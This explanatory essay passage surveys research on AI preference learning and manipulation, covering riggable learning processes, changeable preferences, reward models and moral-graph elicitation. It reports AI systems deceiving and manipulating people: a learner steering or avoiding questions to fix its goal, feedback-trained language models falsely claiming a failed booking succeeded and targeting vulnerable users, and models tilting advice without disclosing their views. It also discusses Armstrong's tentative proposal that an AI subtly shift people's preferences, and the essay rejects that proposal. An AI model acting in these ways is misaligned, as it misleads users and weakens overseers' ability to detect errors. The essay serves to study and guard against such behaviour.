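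Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. Both processes lead to the same best behaviour, but the uninfluenceable one can look strange. In their version of the middle row, if both parents would say banker, the right goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which neither parent recommended.

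The unriggable condition must also hold at every point the AI could reach, because when people respond differently, wordings that look balanced across a whole survey can still let a questioner steer each person in it. Suppose half the public is like Maya and says "keep" with probability 0.8 under A and 0.3 under B, while the other half does the reverse. Each wording then gets 55% support for keeping, and an AI that knows nothing about Maya expects 7.3 from either. Once it learns which half she belongs to, it can choose the wording that makes her more likely to say "keep" and expect 8.8.

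### Unnecessary questions and avoided ones

A riggable learner may accept a guaranteed loss of reward to get the goal it prefers. In the last row of the table, banking is worth 10 to a would-be banker, and medicine is worth 1 to a would-be doctor. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 for a banker and a doctor alike, the child still asks her and gets 9 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggable learners never do this, and that every riggable process would do it under some relabelling of its rewards.

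They also trained a simulated robot that could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1, and the robot learned its goal by walking to a parent. For comparison, they trained a second robot whose goal was whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asked her.

When the first robot already knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", it still walked to the mother and back before taking the money. It scored 9.5, while the other robot went straight to the money and scored 9.9. The first robot made the detour, which gave it no new information, because its learning rule counted only answers it had heard.

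When both parents would say "doctor", the first robot avoided them, so its goal stayed an even mix of the two careers. It took the money and scored 4.9 on that goal. By the mother's standard, it scored −0.1, while the other robot collected the stethoscope and scored 0.9. Similarly, an AI that expects Maya to want the chimpanzee released might never raise the subject, and no rule about how questions are worded would prevent that.

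### Fixing the target before asking

Armstrong and colleagues propose making an AI's goal depend on what would have happened without the AI. If we tell an AI to pursue the goal that someone will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the goal itself. If we tell it to pursue the goal that someone would have written had we never switched it on, it can't change its goal by writing one.

Armstrong's counterfactual map can do the same job, because it records how Maya would answer each question if it were asked first. Suppose the designers decide in advance to count A and B equally. People who would keep the chimpanzee under either wording then score 1, people who would release it under either score 0, and people who give whichever answer the wording favors score ½. Before asking anything, the AI expects Maya's score to be 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × ½ = 0.55.

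If it asks A and she says "keep", she might have a firm view or be following the wording, so her expected score rises to 0.69. The other answers work in the same way:

| Wording | Maya says "keep" | Maya says "release" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69, with probability 0.8 | 0, with probability 0.2 | 0.55 |
| B | 1, with probability 0.3 | 0.36, with probability 0.7 | 0.55 |

Neither question changes the average, so the AI can't push the result towards keeping by asking A. It may still legitimately prefer one question because the answer would be more useful.

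This works only if the AI estimates the map honestly and the designers set the rules beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Many uninfluenceable goals also need precise definitions of ordinary ideas, such as what counts as asking a parent.

### When the AI can change the person

These conditions protect the AI's conclusions about Maya, but an AI that has correctly learned her preferences could still change them afterwards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem by treating a person's preferences as changeable over time and open to influence by an AI. They measure the AI's influence by comparing how the preferences develop to how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing.

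In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want to after seeing one. The AI loses 100 the first time it shows him one and gains 100 each time after that. If it counts his satisfaction at each moment over three or more steps, its best plan is to change his preference by showing them to him.

Armstrong's plan to keep using the preferences a person had at one moment avoids this, because the AI would still judge by Bob's original wishes. But Carroll and colleagues find that the same plan can lock people into their early preferences, and can even give an AI a reason to change them. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even if he was miserable.

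They compare eight possible goals for an AI and find that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. The most cautious allows only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that standard. Planning only a short way ahead doesn't solve the problem either, since a recommendation system that looks one step ahead may choose clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose later.

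In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observed the effects of this incentive by rewarding language models for approval from simulated users. One model learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, a model playing a therapist learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while treating the others properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the change. Extra safety training and filtering helped in some cases, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiments can't establish how often this would happen with real people, but they show that a model can learn to manipulate without anyone intending it.

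Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that asking people what they want already affects what they want. They would limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a chosen baseline, such as a human tutor in education. They also separate what the AI decides from what its designers decide, such as how it frames the options. This distinction is useful for the zoo example, because a questioner that picks wording A from a menu has a different fault from one whose designers gave it only A. But they leave the limits, the baseline and the way of measuring preferences for others to choose.

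### Harmless questions and a steered result

In issue 44 of the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises research on AI safety, a summariser called Richard objects to one-step hypotheticals. He asks why, if we worry that an AI might manipulate people, we should trust it to combine their answers. Even if each question is harmless, the AI could manipulate the result by choosing which questions to ask and how to interpret the replies.

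Slight biases in wording can add up over many questions. Suppose an AI asks 101 separate questions about whether to close the zoo and follows the majority of the answers. With neutral wordings, each answer has a 50% chance of favouring the zoo, and the majority has the same chance. If the AI picks wordings that raise the chance for each answer to 55%, the majority favours the zoo about 84% of the time. With 401 questions, it does so about 98% of the time. A reviewer who looked at only one question might reasonably think a five-point effect was too small to matter.

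Short prompts limit how much each question can change Maya, and the first-question rule stops one question from preparing her for the next. Neither limits which questions the AI chooses. Armstrong's definition removes this choice because the map includes every short question. But a real AI has to estimate most of that map from a few answers, so it still has to choose which questions to ask.

The two conditions from Armstrong and colleagues deal with more of Richard's objection, because they cover the interpretation as well as the questions. If the rule for turning answers into preferences is part of the learning process and the process is uninfluenceable, the AI can't choose a more convenient reading later. However, neither condition requires the rule to be good. A process that always outputs that Maya wants to keep the chimpanzee is uninfluenceable, since nothing the AI does can change the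 output, but the output doesn't depend on anything Maya says or wants. The designers can therefore still steer the result, perhaps without noticing, when they choose how the rule weighs and groups the answers.

Both conditions also depend on what the AI believes. The child in the first row of the table believes that the parents agree. If they actually disagree, the choice of parent determines the career, even though the process formally passes the test.

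A questioner may also steer people without any reward for doing so. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 220 contested questions. Each model first had to choose a side. Then, in new conversations, a user who leaned one way or the other wanted help thinking the question through. The models' replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the model had picked the other side, and 16% of the time when it had picked the same one. In 85% of these critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had a view. All six could argue either side almost equally well on request, so a test of whether they can be even-handed would have missed the problem. These models were giving advice, but a model interviewing Maya could tilt its questions in the same way.

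Warnings may help when a questioner uses tactics that can be pointed out. In an experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to an AI agent that was trying to shift their beliefs. Their beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards its aim on a 0-to-100 scale, but only 3.3 points if the interface pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation. However, a similar interface might show no warning for 101 ordinary questions that are manipulative only in combination.

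The same issue of the newsletter summarises Armstrong's view that no clear line separates manipulation from explanation, because even good explanations simplify and leave things out. Richard thought there might be ways to tell them apart, such as asking how the speaker's reasoning would change if the statement were false or the listener much cleverer. A reviewer can similarly ask whether a questioner's conclusions would change if a different answer were easier to deliver.

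### When Maya rejects the result

Suppose the AI finishes its work honestly and shows Maya a description of what she wants. Armstrong expects her to reject it. He thinks almost everyone has at least a weak tendency to reject values that someone else gives them, and will insist that their true preferences are subtly different. In his view, they object more to being given the values than to the values themselves. This reaction is hard to include in the synthesis because it amounts to a preference for rejecting whatever the synthesis produces.

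Armstrong thanks Tim Genewein for suggesting that the person could take part in the construction. The AI would produce a first version and refine it through further conversations, so that the person felt more committed to the result. This could also catch mistakes. If Maya says that the draft ignores her love of the zoo's old buildings, she may well be right. But involving her conflicts with Armstrong's own warnings that more interaction lets a questioner create more extreme preferences, and that a process people can modify as it runs is almost certainly riggable. Her eventual approval would also be weak evidence, since many volunteers in the Swedish park defended opinions they had never given.

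Armstrong then tentatively suggested that if we were confident the utility function was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it. When a reader asked why, he explained that people's preferences are inconsistent and that they would resist being told what they really want. The reader replied that the AI could simply let people change the result, and they might learn over time that being capricious didn't serve them well. If they discovered the manipulation, they could rebel even more and trust the AI less.

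The reader's objection is persuasive. Moving Maya towards a finished utility function also wouldn't violate either of the conditions on learning, because the AI has already stopped learning. But it would count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which compares her with how she would have been without the AI. A project that checked only whether its learning was riggable could therefore pass while its AI changed people to match the utility function. The person's objections are one of the few remaining signs that the synthesis has gone wrong, and this manipulation would remove them.

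A questioner could learn something about why Maya objects by having her compare the real result with a version that has several deliberate errors, without telling her which is which. If she prefers the real one but rejects it once she learns that a machine produced it, she probably dislikes the source. If she prefers the altered version, the AI should look for a mistake.

### What an outside reviewer should ask to see

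Reading the transcripts would not be enough, because wording A looks like an ordinary question. A reviewer should ask for:

- A statement of what the AI and its owner gain from each possible answer, and whether the system that asks the questions also earns rewards for acting on the answers.
- A test with the rewards swapped, so that releasing the chimpanzee earns 10 and keeping it earns 4. The questioner in the original example would switch to wording B, and the share of people it recorded as wanting to keep the chimpanzee would fall from 80% to 30%. With the fixed map, the average would stay at about 55% even if the AI changed its question.
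- Every wording the AI considered and every subject it decided not to raise, along with the rule for interpreting answers, dated before the first answer arrived.
- A comparison with a questioner that has nothing to gain, uses wordings chosen at random and interprets the answers separately.
- Results for small groups, especially people who are easily influenced. If an AI moves 2% of people by 50 points and leaves everyone else alone, the overall average moves by only one point.
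- If the questioner is a language model, a test like the one by Pradhan and colleagues, which establishes the model's own position first and then measures how far that position tilts what the model writes. For an interviewer, that means its questions and its interpretations of the answers.
- Each version of the result that the person saw, what they objected to and what the AI changed in response. If Maya's objections fade from one version to the next while the utility function stays almost the same, the reviewer should check whether the AI has been changing her mind.

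## Preference-learning systems that ask for a considered answer

Armstrong also suggested that his account of preferences could be useful even if nobody builds a complete utility function. Other methods estimate what people want from their statements, their choices or their views after long reflection. Designers could use his account to explain why each method goes wrong, and base their corrections on that explanation.

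### Correcting other methods

In *Why we need a theory of human values*, Armstrong compares such methods to weather instruments in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature always change together there, so you can identify the weather from any one of them. On the first rainy day, the readings conflict. What people say, do and regret also match fairly well in everyday life, but an AI could create situations where these don't match. Armstrong adds that we would often want it to, since a world without absolute poverty would be one of those situations.

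The methods can fail in ordinary life too. In 1919, some Chicago White Sox baseball players were trying to lose, so anyone who assumed they were trying to win would have misread their play. People also watch frightening films on purpose, so fear doesn't always show what they want to avoid. Most of us recognise these exceptions easily, but nobody has turned that ability into a formal rule.

Designers can add a correction for each failure they notice, but a correction for one case may not cover others. Suppose Maya privately likes the zoo but tells her animal-rights friends that she hates it. A designer might add a rule to ignore what people say in front of friends. That rule wouldn't cover an anonymous review, or one that the zoo paid her to write. On Armstrong's account, her words differ from her judgement because of what she stands to gain or lose by them, which is a reason to trust the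 anonymous review and doubt the paid one.

The June 2019 agenda explains the other failures similarly. Choices reveal a preference only within the mental model the person was using, so if Maya was thinking only about entertaining her nephew, her visits are weak evidence of her view of cages. Armstrong counts value drift during long reflection as a failure to combine the person's preferences properly.

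One reader thought people could leave these problems to wiser, idealised versions of themselves, who could notice faults in the process as well as any outsider. Armstrong thought this was useful but insufficient. He had come up with some of the problems himself, and he didn't trust other people, however idealised, to notice them before altering themselves. He also pointed out that we agree with our own values more than with those of possible future selves. He therefore wanted to settle questions about values early and leave technical problems for later.

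His account is hard to use as a standard because nobody can observe Maya's private judgement directly. A designer has to infer it from the same statements and choices that need correcting, with some help from psychology and from people's ability to tell what others think. The standard can explain a known failure and suggest where similar ones will occur, but it can't confirm that the corrected answer is right.

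### What quick comparisons leave out

Developers often train language models on human feedback. They show people two replies, ask which is better, and use the answers to train a reward model that scores replies. They then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. Each comparison is close to a zero-step question, because the person reacts quickly and nobody asks them to consider a new issue.

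*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that people attach conditions to their wishes, and that comparisons between two replies don't capture those conditions. For example, someone may be happy for a chatbot to do something on request but not by default. Even truthfulness, which most people seemed to value, meant different things to different people.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already studied what happens when people's answers depend on information the reward model isn't given, which they call hidden context. In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and its developer asks students which information they prefer. Students from poorer families need to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme, while richer students would rather read about something else.

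Suppose 60% of the students are richer and choose information about campus visits, while the other 40% choose information about grants. The usual training formula assumes that

chance of choosing A over B = e^U(A) ÷ (e^U(A) + e^U(B))

To match a 60% share, the reward model scores visits higher than grants by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. The chatbot then favours visits for everyone, including students who can't afford college without a grant.

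The 0.41 also differs from Armstrong's weights because it depends on how many students chose visits, not on how much any of them cared. If 99% of students had slightly preferred visits, the gap would have been about 4.6, even if the remaining 1% desperately needed a grant.

With more than two options, the results can be stranger. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this kind of training ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons each one wins. Suppose information about dormitory rules is added as an option. The richer 60% prefer visits, then grants, then rules, and the poorer 40% prefer grants, then rules, then visits. Grants rank first, winning an average of 70% of their comparisons to 60% for visits, even though most people prefer visits to grants.

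| Topic | Against visits | Against grants | Against rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus visits | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Grants | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Dormitory rules | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Grants now come first, even though visits still beat grants in a direct comparison and no one's preferences have changed. The richer students could put visits back in first place by pretending to prefer dormitory rules to grants, which would cut the average for grants to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives people a reason to misreport what they want.

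The same thing can happen with one person's answers. In Armstrong's example, someone wants apples on weekdays and oranges at weekends. If the day isn't recorded, the data show only that this person chooses apples five times out of seven. A reward model trained on those choices would recommend an apple on Sunday. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. This helped them detect a conflict in data where some raters had judged helpfulness and others had judged harmlessness. A wide range shows that some information is missing, but someone still has to find out what it is, perhaps by asking, "Would you still want the apple if it were Sunday?"

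Comparisons can mislead even when one person makes them all and the system knows the context. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show that some priorities apply to a whole decision rule and can disappear when people judge one case at a time. For example, a hospital might have to choose between two patients for each of 100 kidneys, with the patient from the richer side of town always slightly healthier. Someone might choose the healthier patient every time and then be appalled to learn that the richer side got all 100 kidneys.

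This is also a problem for one-step hypotheticals. A partial preference holds everything else fixed, but whether it is fair to give this kidney to a richer patient depends on who gets the others. A questioner can avoid this by asking about the whole rule: "Would it be acceptable if every kidney went to one side of town?" That question is short enough for a one-step hypothetical, but someone has to think to ask it.

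Flanigan and Si also distinguish indifference from conflict. Most people would not care whether a runaway trolley hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag. They might also be unable to choose between their mother and 1,000 strangers, but because they care strongly about both. If they are forced to answer, their choices can look random in both cases. Armstrong's synthesis could also hide the difference, because two opposing preferences with weights of 50 leave a gap of zero, just as having no preference does.

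In simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately. Flanigan and Si also suggest asking people directly for their priorities, then using these to interpret their comparisons. Armstrong similarly chose to record the parts of a composite answer separately. But Flanigan and Si's approach requires people to state their priorities, which can be difficult.

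### Questions about particular cases

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes an experiment that compared instructions people wrote for an AI with choices they made. As few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as their written instructions did. Ellis and Huang attribute most of the difference in accuracy between the two to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. People also misjudged which approach worked better and often picked the less accurate one.

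This supports asking a person to judge a particular case rather than make a general statement. It doesn't show that a hypothetical choice works as well as a real one, or that either works for a subject the person has never considered.

An earlier experiment used a language model to choose the cases. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) recruited 388 people and gave each of them five minutes to convey their preferences. For some, GPT-4 generated the questions and adapted them to earlier answers. Some of these participants judged examples GPT-4 had generated, others answered yes-or-no questions, and the rest answered open-ended ones. The remaining participants wrote a short description of what they wanted or labelled existing examples. Afterwards, everyone judged new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 assigned to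 each person's answers.

The experiment covered three subjects: which articles people would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Some of the questions about bread closely resembled one-step hypotheticals. One was whether stealing would be ethical if you could afford the bread but the shop was closed. A participant said no, because breaking in would damage the shop.

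The interviews predicted people's final answers better than written descriptions did in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better in every subject, though the study was too small to confirm this for the bread. People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and sometimes less.

The email task shows why examples can help. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". An AI that followed the written rule would have rejected an address its user wanted to allow. Armstrong's method would record the person's judgement about the ".edu" address and might treat the rule as a poor summary of that judgement.

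Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to the model changed people's views. The share of people who accepted each new case was about the same after an interview as after writing a description. This is mildly reassuring, but each method had only 20 to 30 participants per subject, so a shift of ten percentage points on one question would have been hard to detect. Changes in opposite directions could also have cancelled out. And people who spent five minutes describing their views had been thinking about the subject too, so their answers don't show what people would have said without reflection.

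### Dialogue that changes the answer

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, wanted people to reflect, because they thought people often form preferences about new subjects by thinking about them. They built a system that works in four steps:

1. It shows the person a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour and asks whether each is acceptable and why.
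2. A language model guesses which features the person is using and suggests others they might consider. The person responds, and can go back to the examples if their view has changed.
3. The system picks the case it is least sure about and asks the person to judge that too.
4. A language model reads the whole conversation and predicts how the person would judge new cases.

In the first study, 21 people decided whether an agent was behaving respectfully as it collected apples among other agents' orchards. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when any course would harm someone. The dialogues averaged about 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second. Afterwards, each participant judged 50 scenarios, and the researchers tested the predictions on some of these.

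| Study | With reflective dialogue | Without it | Small network trained on 30 of the person's judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful behaviour | 68% | 59% | 59% |
| Self-driving cars | 65% | 53% | 79% |

The figures for respect weight accuracy on respectful and disrespectful behaviour equally, so they aren't directly comparable with those for cars. In both studies, the dialogue did better than a similar system that asked for explanations but didn't suggest features. For cars, though, simply collecting more judgements worked better still. The systems used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the scores and the benefit of dialogue could be different now.

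The studies also show when pooling people's judgements is harmful. People disagreed a lot about respect. One participant cared only whether the agent stayed in its own part of the orchard, while three others each used seven features. A network trained on everybody's judgements did no better than chance. People agreed more about cars, and the pooled network scored 77%, almost as high as the individual networks.

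For Armstrong's purposes, the main problem is that participants judged the test scenarios after the dialogue. Several said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Suppose someone begins by caring only about boundaries. The system asks whether collecting rubbish matters too, and the person decides that it does and judges the test scenarios accordingly. The system will predict those judgements well because it has a record of the conversation that changed them. The improvement therefore doesn't show how much the system learned about the person's earlier view.

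Blair and colleagues may not see this as a fault, since they set out to help people develop their preferences. They also report that dialogue helped when participants' opinions stayed the same. To test whether dialogue reveals preferences or changes them, a researcher could ask people to judge half the scenarios before the dialogue and half after it. A comparison group would spend the same time on something unrelated. If dialogue improved predictions of the earlier judgements, it would have revealed preferences people already had, whereas if it improved predictions of only the later ones, it would mostly have changed their minds.

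### Which value is wiser

Moral graph elicitation goes further by asking people to judge changes of mind. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested it on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. The requests came from a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

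GPT-4 asked participants what the chatbot should consider when replying. If someone answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about their own past choices or about a person they admired. The questions were meant to identify what people pay attention to when they choose, excluding anything that is merely a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant where they can reconnect with an old friend needs it to be open, but values being able to talk intimately there.

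GPT-4 then summarised the answer on a "values card", which the participant could edit. About 97% of participants produced one. The cards distinguish between values that share a name. For example, honesty might mean admitting how weak your evidence is, taking care that others don't misunderstand you, or saying what you really feel even when it is hard. Rosa's wish for honesty between friends could be any of these, and each might lead to different advice about Dan.

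Next, GPT-4 wrote stories in which a fictional person stopped relying on one value and adopted another. Participants read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a new value as wiser if it makes the old one unnecessary, either by clarifying what was important about the old value or by balancing it with other concerns. If most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

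The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If some participants think B is wiser than A, and others think C is wiser than B, C gains from both judgements. One value, "informed autonomy", was especially common among women who said they had considered an abortion. As the researchers included more people's judgements, this value rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking based only on direct votes. They take this as a sign that the method can find relevant experience without anyone choosing experts beforehand. But this is only one example, and the researchers themselves decided which experience counted as relevant.

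About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. The graph contained only one small cycle, where people's judgements led back to where they started.

The judgements of wisdom can represent moral growth, which Armstrong's method cannot. Like his meta-preferences, they are about how values fit together. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change seem like a gain in wisdom, and a well-written story could persuade someone that almost any change was an improvement. By Armstrong's standard, these prompts look a lot like the story about kind lies that was too long for Rosa. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own biases could affect the results. One could measure this by giving half the participants a story in which someone moves from A to B, and the other half an equally good story about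 moving from B to A. If both groups saw a gain in wisdom, the stories would be causing those judgements.

Another result is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Participants approved of values written for a different request about as often as those written for their own (38.3% and 38.2%). The researchers conclude that the cards work in new situations. But the system had selected cards that resembled each participant's own value, and people may approve of sympathetic descriptions whatever the situation.

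### How close these systems come to the 2019 proposal

All these systems replace some of the judgements that Armstrong wanted with something easier to collect or more thoroughly considered.

| System | What it shares with the one-step method | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback training | Asks for short judgements | Usually raises no new issue and pools people's answers |
| Li and colleagues | Asks short questions about unfamiliar cases | Each question can influence later answers |
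| Blair and colleagues | Extends one person's judgements to new cases | Suggests criteria and encourages the person to revise their view |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | Ties each value to a context and asks people to judge something new | Uses stories that favour a change, and combines different people's values |
| Flanigan and Si (proposed method) | Keeps a person's conflicting priorities separate | Asks people to describe their priorities themselves |

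None of them combines one person's weighted partial preferences into a utility function. Unlike Armstrong, they also rarely treat the first answer as special.

The three groups that tested interviews, dialogues and moral graphs don't cite Armstrong, so the resemblance seems to come from working on similar problems. Klingefjord and colleagues discuss Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. They object that an AI would have to guess what wiser people would want, using reasoning that nobody could inspect, and they prefer a snapshot of people's values that anyone can examine. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) cites a paper on preference change that Armstrong co-wrote, which is separate from his one-step proposal.

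Nobody appears to have tried the 2019 proposal on people. Armstrong's most complete demonstration was the imaginary robot that sorted cubes and eggs. A first trial could be fairly simple, because a language model can produce unfamiliar cases like the one about the closed shop. Researchers could ask each of several hundred people one such question, in randomly chosen wording, and use their answers to predict what other people would say. A second group could have a five-minute interview before answering the same questions. Comparing the groups would show how much the interview changed people's answers, which none of these studies measured directly.

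### Whether preferences are the right target

Some researchers think AI systems shouldn't aim at preferences at all, so better questions would not satisfy them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are not basic enough to be the target, because people construct them from reasons and values. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's proof about the limits of what can be learned from watching behaviour. Armstrong responded to those limits by turning to people's mental models instead.

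They accept that learning a reward function can work for a narrow task, where people are willing to trade one consideration against another. A general assistant, by contrast, deals with many parts of a person's life, and the person's preferences vary between them and change over time. They also point out that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. Armstrong's synthesis has the same gap.

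"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning each AI system with norms that suit its role, just as people expect certain things of a doctor or a teacher whatever a particular client wants. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate those norms. Different systems could then serve different purposes, and nobody would have to combine all of humanity's preferences into one function.

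Victor's case shows the appeal of this. The views about saving that he held when he was rich would have left him without heating once he was poor. A good financial adviser would discuss the change in his circumstances with him and let him use his savings to keep warm. The adviser wouldn't need to work out whether his true preferences were the ones he had when he was rich or when he was poor.

Other recent work supports parts of this criticism. IEAI (2026), a research brief, observes that most widely used AI systems rely on the assumption that following people's preferences means following their values. Kanwal and Tran add that we can't tell from satisfaction alone whether an AI respects people or has changed what they want. For example, if an AI persuades Victor to enjoy being cold, his living conditions will match his preferences.

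A defender of Armstrong's method could reply that his partial preferences already have some of the features that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find missing. They belong to a particular mental model, they can depend on circumstances, and they exist alongside preferences about which values to have. Armstrong also agrees that people construct the final result. But this reply doesn't justify fixing the result at one moment or forcing it into a single utility function, and much of the criticism is about those two choices.

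A stronger reply is that role norms don't remove the need to know what people want. An adviser whose role is to serve Victor's interests still needs to know whether he would rather sell his house or his paintings. The people who negotiate the norms also have to judge situations they have never faced, such as whether an assistant should tell anyone if it learns that its user is secretly giving away money the family needs. Few people have a ready answer, so a short question about that case is a reasonable way to start. On this view, one-step answers would help people write the norms and help an AI act well within them, while the norms would limit which preferences the AI served.

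Armstrong's answer was more ambitious because he was thinking about a future that AI largely determines. He argued that such a future will contain some answer to what people want, even if nobody states it openly. Norms for advisers and teachers don't obviously determine what should happen to the rest of the universe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have many AI systems, each with a limited role, than one system that decides such things. The case for a complete utility function is much weaker if people can keep AI within those roles. Otherwise, somebody will have to decide what the most powerful systems should aim for, and norms written for assistants may not be enough.
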